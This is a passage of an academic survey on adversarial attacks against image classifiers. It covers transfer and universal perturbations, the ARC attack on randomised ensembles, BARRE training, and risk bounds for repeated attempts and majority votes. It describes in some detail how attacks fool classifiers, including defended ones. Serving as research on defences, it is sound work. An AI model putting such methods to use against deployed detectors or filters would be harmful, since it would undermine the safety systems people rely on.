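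For an upper bound, they looked for a large set of inputs without conflicts, which a deterministic classifier can protect completely. They drew inputs in a random order and kept each one drawn before all its neighbours in the conflict graph. The average probability of the resulting set has a simple formula, and at least one set must have at least that probability. Finding the set with the highest probability is NP-hard.

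The best randomised and deterministic risks both lie between these bounds. At the small budgets common in practice, the bounds almost coincide, so Dai and colleagues expect little difference between randomised and deterministic classifiers there. The upper bound rises sharply once the budget reaches about 3 for MNIST and 4.5 for CIFAR-10, so the bounds no longer determine how much randomising could help.

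Larger conflicts also had little effect. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 3, the researchers found about 3 million conflicts of three inputs and 10 million of four, but including them did not change the lower bound. In tests with three classes and 1,000 images per class, conflicts of three inputs raised the risk only when the risk was already above 0.4.

Dai and colleagues found an effect like the one in the triangle in an experiment with artificial data. They drew 1,000 points from each of three round clouds centred 3 units from the origin. They then compared the best possible risk with that of a simple deterministic classifier, which either divided the plane into three sectors or always gave the same answer. The two risks matched for budgets up to about 2.5 when the clouds were narrow, and up to 2.3 when they were wider. At larger budgets, the simple classifier was no longer optimal, and the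 best solution labelled most points correctly with probability about 1/2. If the centres are evenly spaced, two can meet at a budget of about 2.6 and all three at 3, so the change comes roughly where we would expect from the triangle. However, the experiment did not test every deterministic classifier.

On real images, the gap between trained classifiers and the best possible ones is far larger than any gain from randomising at small budgets. On three CIFAR-10 classes, training a network with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, did not reduce its risk much below 0.6 at a budget for which the best possible risk was close to zero. The best classifiers with a proven guarantee had a risk of 0.27 on MNIST at a budget of 1.52 and 0.6 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1, while the best possible risk was zero in both cases.

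A best possible risk of zero means only that no two training images with different labels are within 2ε of each other. The classifier that achieves it may memorise the training images and their surroundings, so it may do poorly on new ones. The full population of images may also contain conflicts that the sample lacks. The measurements therefore show that conflicts between training images do not explain the high risk of trained networks, but not how robust a network could be on new images.

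García Trillos and colleagues computed approximate risks for four classes from each data set, using a general algorithm for multimarginal transport. The algorithm gives a lower bound on the best randomised risk, and its running time grows roughly as n^K for n images and K classes. On CIFAR-10, the risk rose similarly whether the budget limited the total length of the change or the change to each pixel. On MNIST, the risk rose much more abruptly with the per-pixel budget. They did not compute the best deterministic risk, so these results do not show how much the defender would gain by randomising.

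## Attacks fixed before the classifier is known

An attacker often can't see the classifier it wants to fool, but it can still use a transfer attack, which is one kind of fixed attack. It perturbs inputs until they fool a classifier of its own, called a surrogate, and then sends the same inputs to the target.

Pinot and colleagues prove that the game with penalties has no pure equilibrium. From this they argue that an attack meant to work on every classifier does less harm than one tailored to the classifier at hand, a conclusion they call "no free lunch for transferable attacks". In game terms, the max-min is strictly below the min-max.

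### Whether the claim follows

A pure equilibrium requires a zero duality gap and an optimal pure strategy for each player. If there is no pure equilibrium, either the gap is positive, or it is zero and at least one player has no optimal pure strategy. Only a positive gap supports the claim. Pinot and colleagues state that the strict inequality follows from their theorem, but they do not separately rule out a zero gap.

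The other possibility occurs in an earlier threshold game, where the defender can bring the adversarial risk as close to zero as desired but no threshold is best. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium, yet its value is zero whoever moves first. Its attacker faces no penalty, so the game is a counterexample to the inference but not to the claim.

The theorem about mixtures supplies most of the missing argument. For any deterministic classifier with a decision boundary, some mixture lowers the attacker's best payoff. No fixed attack can guarantee more than it gets against that mixture, because its payoff there is an average over the mixture's classifiers, and an average is never below the smallest value. If a best deterministic classifier h\* exists and has a boundary, then

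max-min ≤ best payoff against the mixture < best payoff against h\* = min-max

and the gap is positive. What remains to be proved is that h\* exists. Otherwise the improvement from mixing could shrink to nothing along a sequence of better and better classifiers.

In the example with two bell curves, h\* exists. Under the mass penalty, the attacker's best payoff against a known classifier is λ times the ordinary error rate plus (1 − λ) times the adversarial risk. The boundary at 0 minimises both, so it is the best deterministic classifier. With λ = 0.5, the min-max is 0.234, while the mixture described earlier limits every attack to at most 0.185. The claim is correct here, even for fixed attacks that randomise. Under the norm penalty with the same λ, a tailored attack gets 0.289 against the best classifier, while the best fixed attack guarantees 0.195.

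Pinot and colleagues also make the stronger claim that such a general attack is never a best response to any single classifier, but a positive gap does not imply this. In the game with two classifiers and three data points, moving the −1 inputs left guarantees an error rate of 1/2, the most that any fixed deterministic attack can guarantee. This attack is also a best response to the left classifier, because it makes that classifier misclassify every input.

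Without a penalty, an attacker who fixes the attack before the classifier is known may be at no disadvantage. If the defender can use any two-class classifier, some fixed attack, possibly a randomised one, guarantees as much as a tailored attack achieves against the best classifier. In Pal and Vidal's game, the Fast Gradient Method does as well as any attack that takes the defence into account.

### What a known attack can secure

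Fixed attacks differ in how much the perturbation may vary between inputs. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes attacks on models for tissue images by whether the attacker knows the image itself, only its class, or neither. An attacker who knows neither has to use a universal perturbation, a single vector added to every input.

The table gives the error rate that each kind of attack guarantees in three earlier games when the defender picks the best reply, knowing the attack but not the outcome of any random draw. For comparison, the last column gives the error rate of a tailored attack on the best single classifier.

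| Game | Single vector | Fixed deterministic attack | Fixed randomised attack | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, four inputs, ε = 0.5 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Two classifiers, three points, ε = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Triangle, every classifier allowed, ε = 0.55 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

A defender who knows the vector can subtract it from every input, which is equivalent to shifting the classifier. This makes the vector useless in the threshold game and in the triangle. In the game with two classifiers, the defender cannot shift either, so the vector still causes errors.

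The attacker can do better by drawing the vector at random. In the threshold game this raises the guarantee from 0 to 1/8. With the two classifiers, adding 1 or −1 with equal probability raises it from 1/2 to 5/8.

### One vector for every image

Universal perturbations can be effective against a network that has not been trained to resist them. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) builds one by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change the network's label for an image, the method adds the smallest further change that does, then scales the result back to the budget.

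They used 10,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and allowed each pixel to change by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. On 50,000 new images, the vectors changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on the network. When they tried each vector on five other networks, it changed between 39.2% and 74.0%. (These rates count any changed label, including one that was already wrong.)

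One vector works on so many images because the directions towards the nearest decision boundary are similar across images. In one network, a random vector drawn from the 100 main directions changed nearly 38% of the labels, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length drawn from all directions.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then retrained a network on images perturbed with ten of its universal vectors. A new vector, computed for the retrained network, changed 76.2% of the labels, down from 93.7% before retraining. After a second round of retraining the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%. Because the attacker computed a new vector each time, these figures measure how well a vector tailored to the retrained network works, not how often the old vectors would still change its labels.

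Retraining only against the latest vectors is a form of alternating best responses, which can cycle. In *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid this with fictitious play, a method in which each player responds to the average of all the opponent's past moves. In matching pennies, for example, each player's share of heads approaches one half. In full fictitious play, the defender would keep every past classifier and draw one at random. To save memory, Pérolat and colleagues instead trained a single network on all the vectors found so far.

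They tested each network on a new vector not yet in its training data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy under attack almost matched accuracy on clean images when each pixel could change by up to 8 levels. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16 levels, the method also did better than ordinary adversarial training, which gave no protection, a failure they attribute to the unusually large budget. The data and budgets differ from those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, but the results suggest that keeping old perturbations in the training data helps.

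Recent papers measure separately how much an attack weakens when it uses one perturbation for all images and when it is made without knowing the network. In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026), a single perturbation confined to a band of the image made a detector accept about 35% of AI-generated images as real. Perturbations computed for each image were more effective. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that universal perturbations for CIFAR-10 networks fooled other networks about as often as they fooled the network they were computed on, or slightly less often. All of these networks were ResNet-18s, which probably made transfer easier.

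### Attacking several classifiers at once

An attacker who does not know which classifier is the target may have a list of likely ones. Perdomo and Singer define the optimal attack on a finite list as the one that maximises the lowest error rate among its classifiers. This is the attacker's equilibrium strategy in a game where the defender picks a classifier from the list.

An attack on the average of several classifiers may not guarantee the attacker any errors. Suppose the attacker can move an input to either of two points. The first point fools two of three classifiers, and the second fools only the third classifier. An attack on the average always chooses the first point because it fools more classifiers. A defender who knows this can use the third classifier and make no errors. If the attacker instead chooses each point half the time, every classifier errs with probability 1/2.

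The attacker doesn't need to randomise if some point within reach fools the whole list. For two-class linear classifiers, Perdomo and Singer find such a point with a loss that is positive when a classifier is right and zero when it is wrong:

max( 0, y(w·(x + v) + b) )

Here v is the perturbation, and w and b are the classifier's weights and intercept. The weighted sum of these losses is convex in v, so when a common point exists, gradient descent can bring the sum as close to zero as desired. This case is easy, although finding the best attack is NP-hard in general.

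The guarantee covers only the classifiers on the list. A target that is not on it may resist the attack completely.

### Training an attack against a whole class

Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, replace the list with a class of classifiers, such as all networks with a given architecture. The attacker knows the class and has data similar to the target's training data, but cannot query the target. It trains a generator g, a network that turns an input x, its label y and some random noise z into a perturbed input within the budget. It also trains a representative classifier f from the class to label the perturbed inputs correctly. The two play

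max over g of ( min over f of E( ℓ(f(g(x, y, z)), y) ) )

where ℓ is a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss that networks usually minimise in training.

Bose and colleagues prove that the max-min equals the min-max if the loss, the distance and the class of classifiers are convex and the generator can produce any measurable attack within the budget. The proof uses Fan's theorem much as Meunier and colleagues do for convex losses. A randomised attack fixed in advance then guarantees as much loss as a tailored attack causes to the best classifier in the class. The theorem covers the class of all measurable functions and linear classifiers on fixed features, but not networks of a fixed architecture, because they do not form a convex set.

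They take the theorem to imply that an equilibrium exists, which again requires both players to have optimal strategies. For linear classifiers with logistic loss, the defender may not have an optimal strategy. If the classes remain separable under attack, larger weights always lower the loss, so no choice of weights is best.

#### A deterministic attack on linear classifiers

For linear classifiers with a limit on each feature's change, Bose and colleagues derive an equilibrium in which the attack is deterministic. Let w\* be the weights with the lowest worst-case logistic loss, and suppose none of them is zero. The optimal attack is

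g\*(x, y) = x − y ε sign(w\*)

The defender keeps w\* even after learning the attack, because nearby weights have the same signs and g\* is therefore also the worst attack on them. This means the loss under g\* has a local minimum at w\*, and because the loss is convex, the minimum is global. If a weight is zero, the formula does not specify how to move that feature. In the game with robust and non-robust features, the attack had to move such features by exactly the right amount.

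The attack adds one vector to all +1 inputs and the opposite vector to all −1 inputs. The defender knows both vectors but cannot undo the attack, because choosing which one to subtract requires knowing the label.

In one example, inputs lie on a line, ε = 0.5, and the two classes are equally common. Three quarters of the +1 inputs are at 2 and the rest at −1, while three quarters of the −1 inputs are at −2 and the rest at 1. The classifier's score is wx. The attack moves every input to 1.5 or −1.5, and the classifier's best reply is w = ln 3/1.5, or about 0.73. This weight also minimizes the worst-case loss, so neither side gains by switching.

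#### The attack as maximum uncertainty

If the defender may use any classifier, its best reply under cross-entropy is to report the true probability of each label at each perturbed point. Its expected loss is then the conditional entropy, the average over perturbed points x′ of

−Σ p(y | x′) log p(y | x′)

where the sum runs over the labels. The attacker's aim is therefore to make the labels as uncertain as possible given the perturbed inputs. For a smaller class F, Bose and colleagues define the F-entropy as the lowest expected cross-entropy that any classifier in F can reach. It is never below the conditional entropy. The optimal attack depends on the data, the budget and the class, but not on any particular target.

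The table gives both quantities for the example on the line.

| | Lowest loss, linear classifiers | Lowest loss, all classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.42 | 0 |
| After the attack | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Before the attack, each position has only one label, so an unrestricted classifier can predict the label with certainty. After the attack, each position has a 3:1 mixture of labels, and no classifier can achieve a cross-entropy below 0.56. However, the lowest error rate of a linear classifier is 1/4 both before and after the attack, so a guaranteed increase in cross-entropy does not guarantee more errors.

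#### Results on digits and photographs

In the experiments, Bose and colleagues also rewarded the representative classifier for doing well on clean data, and found that the strongest attacks required this. The target classifiers had not been trained on the generator's attacks, so the results measure transfer rather than what the attack guarantees against a defender who knows it.

When the attacker knew the architecture but not the exact training data, the generator fooled the target classifiers 89.5% of the time on MNIST, the same as the best earlier method, and 87.0% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.0% for the best earlier method. A generator trained against a ResNet-18 produced error rates of 80.2% to 93.8% on four other CIFAR-10 architectures. The best earlier method in that test, Diverse Inputs, which randomly resizes and pads the image while computing the attack, produced error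 rates of 74.0% to 87.1%.

Adversarially trained networks were much harder to fool. Their error rate rose only from 12.9% to 21.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.8% to 5.9% on MNIST. In tests by Pinot and colleagues, a tailored attack with almost the same budget caused a 58% error rate on a different adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

### How far transfer attacks fall short now

Attack methods have improved greatly since then. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 100 of them under common conditions. The table shows four methods that computed perturbations for 1,000 images on a ResNet-50, with a limit of 16/255 per pixel. The third column gives the average result on seven other networks that had no defence.

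| Method | Errors on the ResNet-50 (%) | Average errors on other networks (%) | Errors on an adversarially trained network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Fast Gradient Sign Method | 99.6 | 19.6 | 39.7 |
| Diverse Inputs | 98.7 | 50.9 | 41.4 |
| Maximin Expected Flatness | 99.3 | 86.7 | 47.6 |
| Operator-Perturbation-based Stochastic optimization | 99.8 | 96.5 | 60.9 |

The basic iterative attack overfits the surrogate. Maximin Expected Flatness searches for perturbations that still work when changed slightly, and the last method averages over many random transformations and perturbations. Against ordinary networks, the disadvantage of not knowing the target has fallen from 80 percentage points to about 3. Most of the old shortfall therefore came from weak methods, not from a duality gap. This is consistent with the theory, because the designers of the target networks did not prepare for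 these attacks.

Attacks can still transfer poorly when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. A baseline attack in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) generates whole images instead of adding small perturbations. It produced the chosen label 93.33% of the time on the known network, but an average of 0.20% of the time on five others.

The choice of surrogate also matters. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) tested nine attacks on 181 networks and found that attacks usually worked better when the surrogate and the target were either both defended or both undefended. One attack on defended CIFAR-10 networks increased errors by 3.40 percentage points with an undefended surrogate and by 17.19 points with a defended one. The ResNet-50 in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues was undefended,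 so the benchmark's results may understate the danger to adversarially trained networks.

Fenaux and colleagues treat the choice of surrogate and target as a game. The table gives the average error rates on ImageNet for VNI-FGSM, an iterative gradient attack.

| | Undefended target (%) | Defended target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

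An attacker who commits openly to one kind of surrogate can guarantee an error rate of 34.84%. If the defender commits first and the attacker knows the choice, the error rate is 36.41%, so the duality gap is 1.57 points. The attacker can recover most of this gap by randomising, since using the undefended surrogate with probability 0.053 guarantees 36.07%. With the same attack on CIFAR-10, the game has a pure equilibrium in which both sides use defended networks.

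An attacker who knew whether the target was defended gained between 0.02 and 1.04 points over the mixed equilibrium in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and data set, and nothing in the other seven. Differences this small could depend on which networks were averaged. They also measure only the value of knowing the type of target, since the attacker never sees the target network itself.

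## Mixtures of neural networks under attack

A defender who trains neural networks can choose from only a few classifiers, not from every possible decision region. With so few classifiers, drawing one at random for each input may lower the adversarial risk, depending on how often the attacker can fool several of them with the same perturbation.

### The matching penny gap

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues measure this with two quantities for each labelled input:

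- V is the total weight of the classifiers that the attacker can fool within its budget, if it may use a different perturbation for each one.
- S is the largest total weight that the attacker can fool with a single perturbation.

The difference V − S is the matching penny gap. It is positive when classifiers fail in different places, so the attacker has to guess which one the defender will draw.

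The average adversarial risk of the separate classifiers, weighted by how often the defender uses each one, is E(V). The mixture's risk is E(S), because the attacker must choose one perturbation before the draw. Subtracting one from the other gives

risk of the mixture = average risk of its classifiers − E(V − S)

This holds for any number of classes and any kind of classifier. The gap is never negative, so a mixture is always at least as robust as its classifiers are on average. It beats the best single classifier exactly when

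E(V − S) > average risk − risk of the best classifier

If two classifiers are equally robust, any positive expected gap makes their mixture more robust than either one. If one classifier's risk is higher by δ, an equal mixture is more robust than the better classifier only when the expected gap exceeds δ/2.

The table applies the formula to the equal mixture of two linear classifiers in the four-point example described earlier, where the budget is 1.

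| Input | Label | Share of data | V | S | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | +1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−2.7, 1.1) | −1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (2.7, 1.1) | −1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (0, −2) | −1 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each classifier fails on one of the two outer −1 inputs, where mixing neither helps nor hurts on average. Both classifiers are vulnerable at (0, −2), but the attacker has to push the input up and right to fool one and up and left to fool the other. The expected gap is 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, so mixing lowers the risk from 1/3 to 1/4.

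A good mixture can consist of very poor classifiers. Suppose the only input is at the origin, and the base set contains every linear classifier whose boundary is exactly ε away. The attacker can fool each classifier, but only by moving the input to the one point where its boundary touches the ball of allowed perturbations. This point is different for every classifier, so each has a risk of 1 but a uniform mixture over all directions has a risk of 0. However, the gap is always zero for classifiers whose +1 regions are nested, such as the thresholds discussed earlier, because a single perturbation of an input fools every classifier that the attacker can fool on that input.

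### The first tests, in 2020 and 2021

Pinot and colleagues built a mixture of two networks with a method they call boosted adversarial training. They trained the first network adversarially. They then perturbed the training images to fool it and trained the second network on those images in the ordinary way. The defender used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

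The attack on the mixture was adaptive PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that raises the average loss of the two networks. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 8/255, the mixture had an accuracy of 0.55 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.42 for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 0.40 and 0.26. On unperturbed images, the mixture was two or three percentage points less accurate than the single network.

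The theorem that motivated this method assumes that the attacker incurs a penalty for each perturbation, but the PGD attacker in the test had no penalty. Without one, a mixture may be unable to improve on the best single classifier, as in the example with two bell curves.

A year later, Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. At each step they perturbed a batch of images to fool the current mixture and used the batch to update one randomly chosen network. Occasionally they updated the mixture weights instead. Under an adapted version of AutoPGD, a stronger gradient attack, the mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by just over one percentage point, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Each result was the better of two runs, and Meunier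 and colleagues found it hard to draw precise conclusions from so few runs.

### Why a standard attack misses errors

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that adaptive PGD can fail badly against mixtures. For linear classifiers, the gradient of the average loss is a weighted sum of the individual classifiers' gradients. PGD therefore attacks a kind of average classifier, which the defender may never use.

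For example, suppose an input with label +1 is at the origin and the attacker's budget is 1. One classifier outputs −1 if the first coordinate exceeds 0.8, and the other outputs −1 if the second coordinate does. The defender uses each classifier half of the time. Each classifier's score is 0.8 minus its coordinate, and the loss is logistic.

| Perturbed input | Average loss | Probability of an error |
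|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.37 | 0 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.65 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.58 | 1/2 |

The two gradients are perpendicular and equal in size, so PGD moves the input along the diagonal. It stops at (0.71, 0.71), where the average loss is highest but neither classifier makes an error. Moving straight towards either boundary would have fooled one of them. More computation does not help, because PGD is maximising the wrong quantity. In one experiment, the mixture's accuracy was 62.95% with ten random restarts, slightly higher than the 61.10% without them.

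Dbouk and Shanbhag propose an attack designed for mixtures, which they call ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers). It goes through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most. For each classifier:

1. It estimates the direction and distance to the nearest decision boundary.
2. It adds a push in that direction to the current perturbation. If the boundary is within reach, the push is just long enough to fool this classifier after the next step.
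3. It rescales the total to the allowed length.
4. It keeps the new perturbation only if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise.

For neural networks, ARC treats each boundary as flat near the current point, takes a short step and repeats the procedure. With linear two-class classifiers that all label the input correctly, ARC provably finds a perturbation that fools at least one whenever such a perturbation exists, but it may not find the one that fools the most classifiers.

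### The corrected figures

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained new mixtures with the method of Pinot and colleagues and attacked them in both ways. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255. The single network is also the first network in each mixture.

| Network | Single network, PGD (%) | Mixture, adaptive PGD (%) | Mixture, ARC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
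| ResNet-20 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23 | 59.27 | 44.59 |
| VGG-16 | 49.02 | 57.82 | 42.93 |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73 | 61.61 | 47.43 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88 | 63.86 | 48.65 |

Under ARC, every mixture was less robust than its first network. The same was true on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the mixture weights, the defender always did best by using the first network alone.

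Adaptive PGD was too weak, because an attacker could do better by ignoring the second network and running ordinary PGD on the first. For ResNet-20, this fools the first network on 54% of the images, and the defender uses that network about 90% of the time. The mixture therefore errs at least 49% of the time, so its accuracy is at most 51%, compared with the 61% measured under adaptive PGD. The same calculation casts doubt on the original result from 2020. If the first network there was as vulnerable as the adversarially trained network in the comparison, attacking it alone would produce an error rate of at least 0.8 × 58% ≈ 46%, and the accuracy could not exceed 54%, but the reported figure was 55%.

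Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks trained with DVERGE, a method that gives each network different weaknesses. Each network still labelled about 87% of the images correctly when the perturbations targeted one of the others, which suggests a large matching penny gap. An equal mixture of the three had an accuracy of 43.36% under adaptive PGD, but only 14.88% under ARC.

If no perturbation fooled more than two of the three networks, the error rate could not exceed 2/3. To reach 85%, the attacker must be able to fool all three with a single perturbation on at least 55% of the images. Such perturbations can exist even if those made for one network do not fool the others.

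### How much a mixture can gain

In a second paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out how robust a mixture can be if its classifiers have known risks. With two classifiers, the answer is simple. Let the defender use the first with probability α. Every input belongs to one of five groups:

| What the attacker can do | Probability of an error |
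|---|---|
| Fool neither classifier | 0 |
| Fool only the first | α |
| Fool only the second | 1 − α |
| Fool both with one perturbation | 1 |
| Fool either, but not both at once | the larger of α and 1 − α |

As α changes, the mixture's risk follows one straight line below α = 1/2 and another above it. Its lowest value is therefore at 0, 1/2 or 1. Write R₁ and R₂ for the two risks and P for the share of inputs in the last group. The equal mixture has the risk

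(R₁ + R₂ − P)/2

This is lower than both R₁ and R₂ exactly when P is greater than the difference between them. Otherwise the defender should use the more robust classifier every time.

Weights such as 0.8 and 0.2 can therefore never be the only best choice against an attacker who faces no penalties. Both teams had searched for the best weights using adaptive PGD and found the optimum at 0.8 or 0.9, which was a sign that the attack was missing errors. With three classifiers there are ten candidates to check: each classifier alone, each pair in equal shares, all three in equal shares, and one classifier with weight 1/2 and the other two with weight 1/4 each. For larger mixtures, Dbouk and Shanbhag use a subgradient method similar to the one described earlier.

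For M classifiers, ordered from the lowest risk R₁ to the highest R_M, the mixture's risk is at least the smallest of

R₁, R₂/2, R₃/3, …, R_M/M

An attacker facing k equally weighted classifiers, ordered from most to least robust, can always target the last one. This causes an error rate of at least R_k/k, where R_k is that classifier's own error rate under attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that unequal weights cannot bring the mixture's error rate below the smallest of R_1, R_2/2, ..., R_k/k, and that no better lower bound exists if only the individual error rates under attack are known.

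This explains why boosted adversarial training had little chance of working. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, its second network has a risk of 1 because it does not learn to resist attacks on itself. The bound is then the smaller of R₁ and 1/2, so adding the second network can help only if the first has a risk above 1/2. In the 2022 tests, the ResNet-18 and the WideResNet had risks of about 0.48, so no choice of mixture weights could have lowered these risks.

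A mixture is also never less robust than its worst classifier. Deterministic ensembles that add the scores of several networks have no such guarantee. Suppose the attacker can fool one network on half of the inputs and another network on the other half, each time with a very large wrong score. The summed score is then wrong on every input, while a mixture of the two networks has a risk of at most 1/2.

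### Training networks to fail in different places

Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design a training method called BARRE (Boosting Algorithm for Robust Randomized Ensembles). It starts with one adversarially trained network. Each new network begins as a copy of the last one and trains on images perturbed to fool the whole current mixture, including the new network. This is the main difference from boosted adversarial training, which trains its second network only on attacks against the first. BARRE also recomputes the mixture's weights regularly during training.

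The next table gives accuracy under ARC, again with 8/255 per pixel. For comparison, one column shows a mixture of networks that Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained independently from different random starting points.

| Network and mixture size | Data | Single network (%) | Separately trained mixture (%) | BARRE mixture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 5 | CIFAR-10 | 41.99 | 45.77 | 47.35 |
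| MobileNetV1, 5 | CIFAR-10 | 46.22 | 49.57 | 49.91 |
| ResNet-18, 4 | CIFAR-10 | 48.72 | 51.43 | 52.13 |
| ResNet-20, 5 | CIFAR-100 | 17.69 | 19.65 | 21.11 |
| MobileNetV1, 5 | CIFAR-100 | 23.45 | 25.74 | 27.53 |
| ResNet-18, 4 | CIFAR-100 | 24.15 | 26.73 | 26.93 |

BARRE improved on a single network by 2.8 to 5.4 percentage points. Most of this gain came from simply having several robust networks, since the separately trained mixtures gained 2.0 to 3.8 points. The gains are far from the theoretical limit. If all four ResNet-18s had the same risk on CIFAR-10 as the single network, about 0.51, the bound would allow a mixture risk as low as 0.13. The actual risk was 0.48, because a perturbation that fools one network usually fools the others too.

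These figures are more credible than those from 2020 because the attack takes the mixture into account. But ARC's guarantee covers only linear two-class classifiers, so a better attack on networks could still reduce the gains. It could also reduce the improvements on photographs that Xie and colleagues reported in 2023 for their method, FRAT.

It is also doubtful that the improvement comes from randomness. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared BARRE with MRBoost, a method for training deterministic ensembles that add up the scores of all their networks. With four networks on CIFAR-10, the accuracies under attack were 46.44% for BARRE and 46.34% for MRBoost with ResNet-20, 49.38% and 49.36% with MobileNetV1, and 52.13% and 52.15% with ResNet-18. Both methods have to store all four networks, but BARRE's mixture needed only a quarter of the computation per image. The practical advantage of mixtures in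 these tests is therefore their lower computation, which suits a device with enough memory but little computing power.

### An attacker who tries again

Adversarial risk counts errors when the attacker gets one attempt per input, but some attackers can make many attempts. A spammer can send the same message a thousand times and may need only one copy to get through, whereas a car may read a given road sign only once.

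Suppose the defender draws from four networks with equal probability for each input, and the attacker has a perturbation that fools one of them. One attempt succeeds with probability 1/4. If each attempt brings a fresh draw, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (3/4)^N

which is 0.58 for three attempts and 0.94 for ten. Against a deterministic classifier, sending the same input again always gives the same answer.

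Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that defenders should avoid randomness where possible if the attacker knows the model. Even a second attempt can reverse the ranking of two defences. In the example with four points in the plane, the mixture errs with probability 1/2 on each of the three −1 inputs, which together make up half of the data, and never on the +1 input. Its risk after N attempts is therefore 1/2 × (1 − (1/2)^N).

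| Attempts | Mixture | Best linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

With unlimited attempts, the attacker eventually succeeds on every input where it can fool at least one of the defender's networks, so a finite mixture is no more robust than its worst member. The matching penny gap, which helps the defender against a single attempt, hurts the defender here because it comes from inputs on which the networks have different weaknesses.

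How quickly the risk rises with further attempts depends on both the average error and how the errors are spread over the inputs. If a mixture has a risk of 1/4 because the attacker always succeeds on a quarter of the inputs and never on the rest, further attempts do not raise the risk. If the attacker succeeds with probability 1/4 on every input, ten attempts raise the risk to 0.94.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues acknowledge the problem of repeated attempts but analyse expected accuracy, which is the right measure if each error does the same harm and the attacker gets one attempt per input. A defender could also limit the damage from repeated attempts by blocking repeated queries or reusing the first draw whenever the same input returns. Reusing the draw is a weak defence on its own, because the attacker can get a new draw by changing one pixel very slightly.

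Lucas and colleagues also argue that deterministic defences are easier to evaluate, and that removing randomness does not weaken a defence that is truly robust. Randomness makes evaluation harder partly because, when a defence adds random noise to its inputs, an evaluator has to estimate both the error rate and the gradients from samples. Pinot and colleagues warn that using too few samples can bias the attack. A mixture of two networks avoids this problem, because an evaluator can compute the expected accuracy exactly. Pinot and colleagues did so, but their result was still too optimistic because their attack maximised the wrong quantity.

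### Replacing the draw with a vote

A defender can remove the randomness by taking a majority vote among the networks. With four equally weighted networks, if the attacker can fool only one at a time, the majority is always right and repeating the attack doesn't help. If one perturbation fools three of the four into giving the same wrong label, the vote is wrong every time, while the mixture would still be right a quarter of the time.

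Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, prove a general result about such votes for two classes. It also covers defences with infinitely many possible draws, such as those that add noise. The defender draws t random settings once, keeps them, and answers every input with the majority of the t resulting classifiers. For each input, let e be the highest probability of an error that the attacker could cause against the original random defence. Choose a margin η between 0 and 1/2 and a small number δ. If A is the number of perturbations the attacker can choose from and

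t = (100/η²) × log(A/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the settings drawn, the adversarial risk of the vote is at most

δ + the share of inputs with e ≥ 1/2 − η

For an input with e below 1/2 − η, every perturbation leaves most possible settings correct. At any one perturbation, the probability that the majority vote of t sampled settings is wrong falls exponentially in t. Adding these probabilities over all A perturbations gives the logarithm in the formula.

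The vote therefore protects inputs on which the random defence was clearly more often right than wrong. If e is 1/4 on every input, a large enough vote reduces the risk from 1/4 to almost zero. If e is 0.6 on every input, the theorem guarantees nothing, and the vote may fail on all of them. For a random defence with risk r, e is above the cut-off on at most a share 2r/(1 − 2η) of inputs. If r = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the vote's risk is therefore at most about 0.25.

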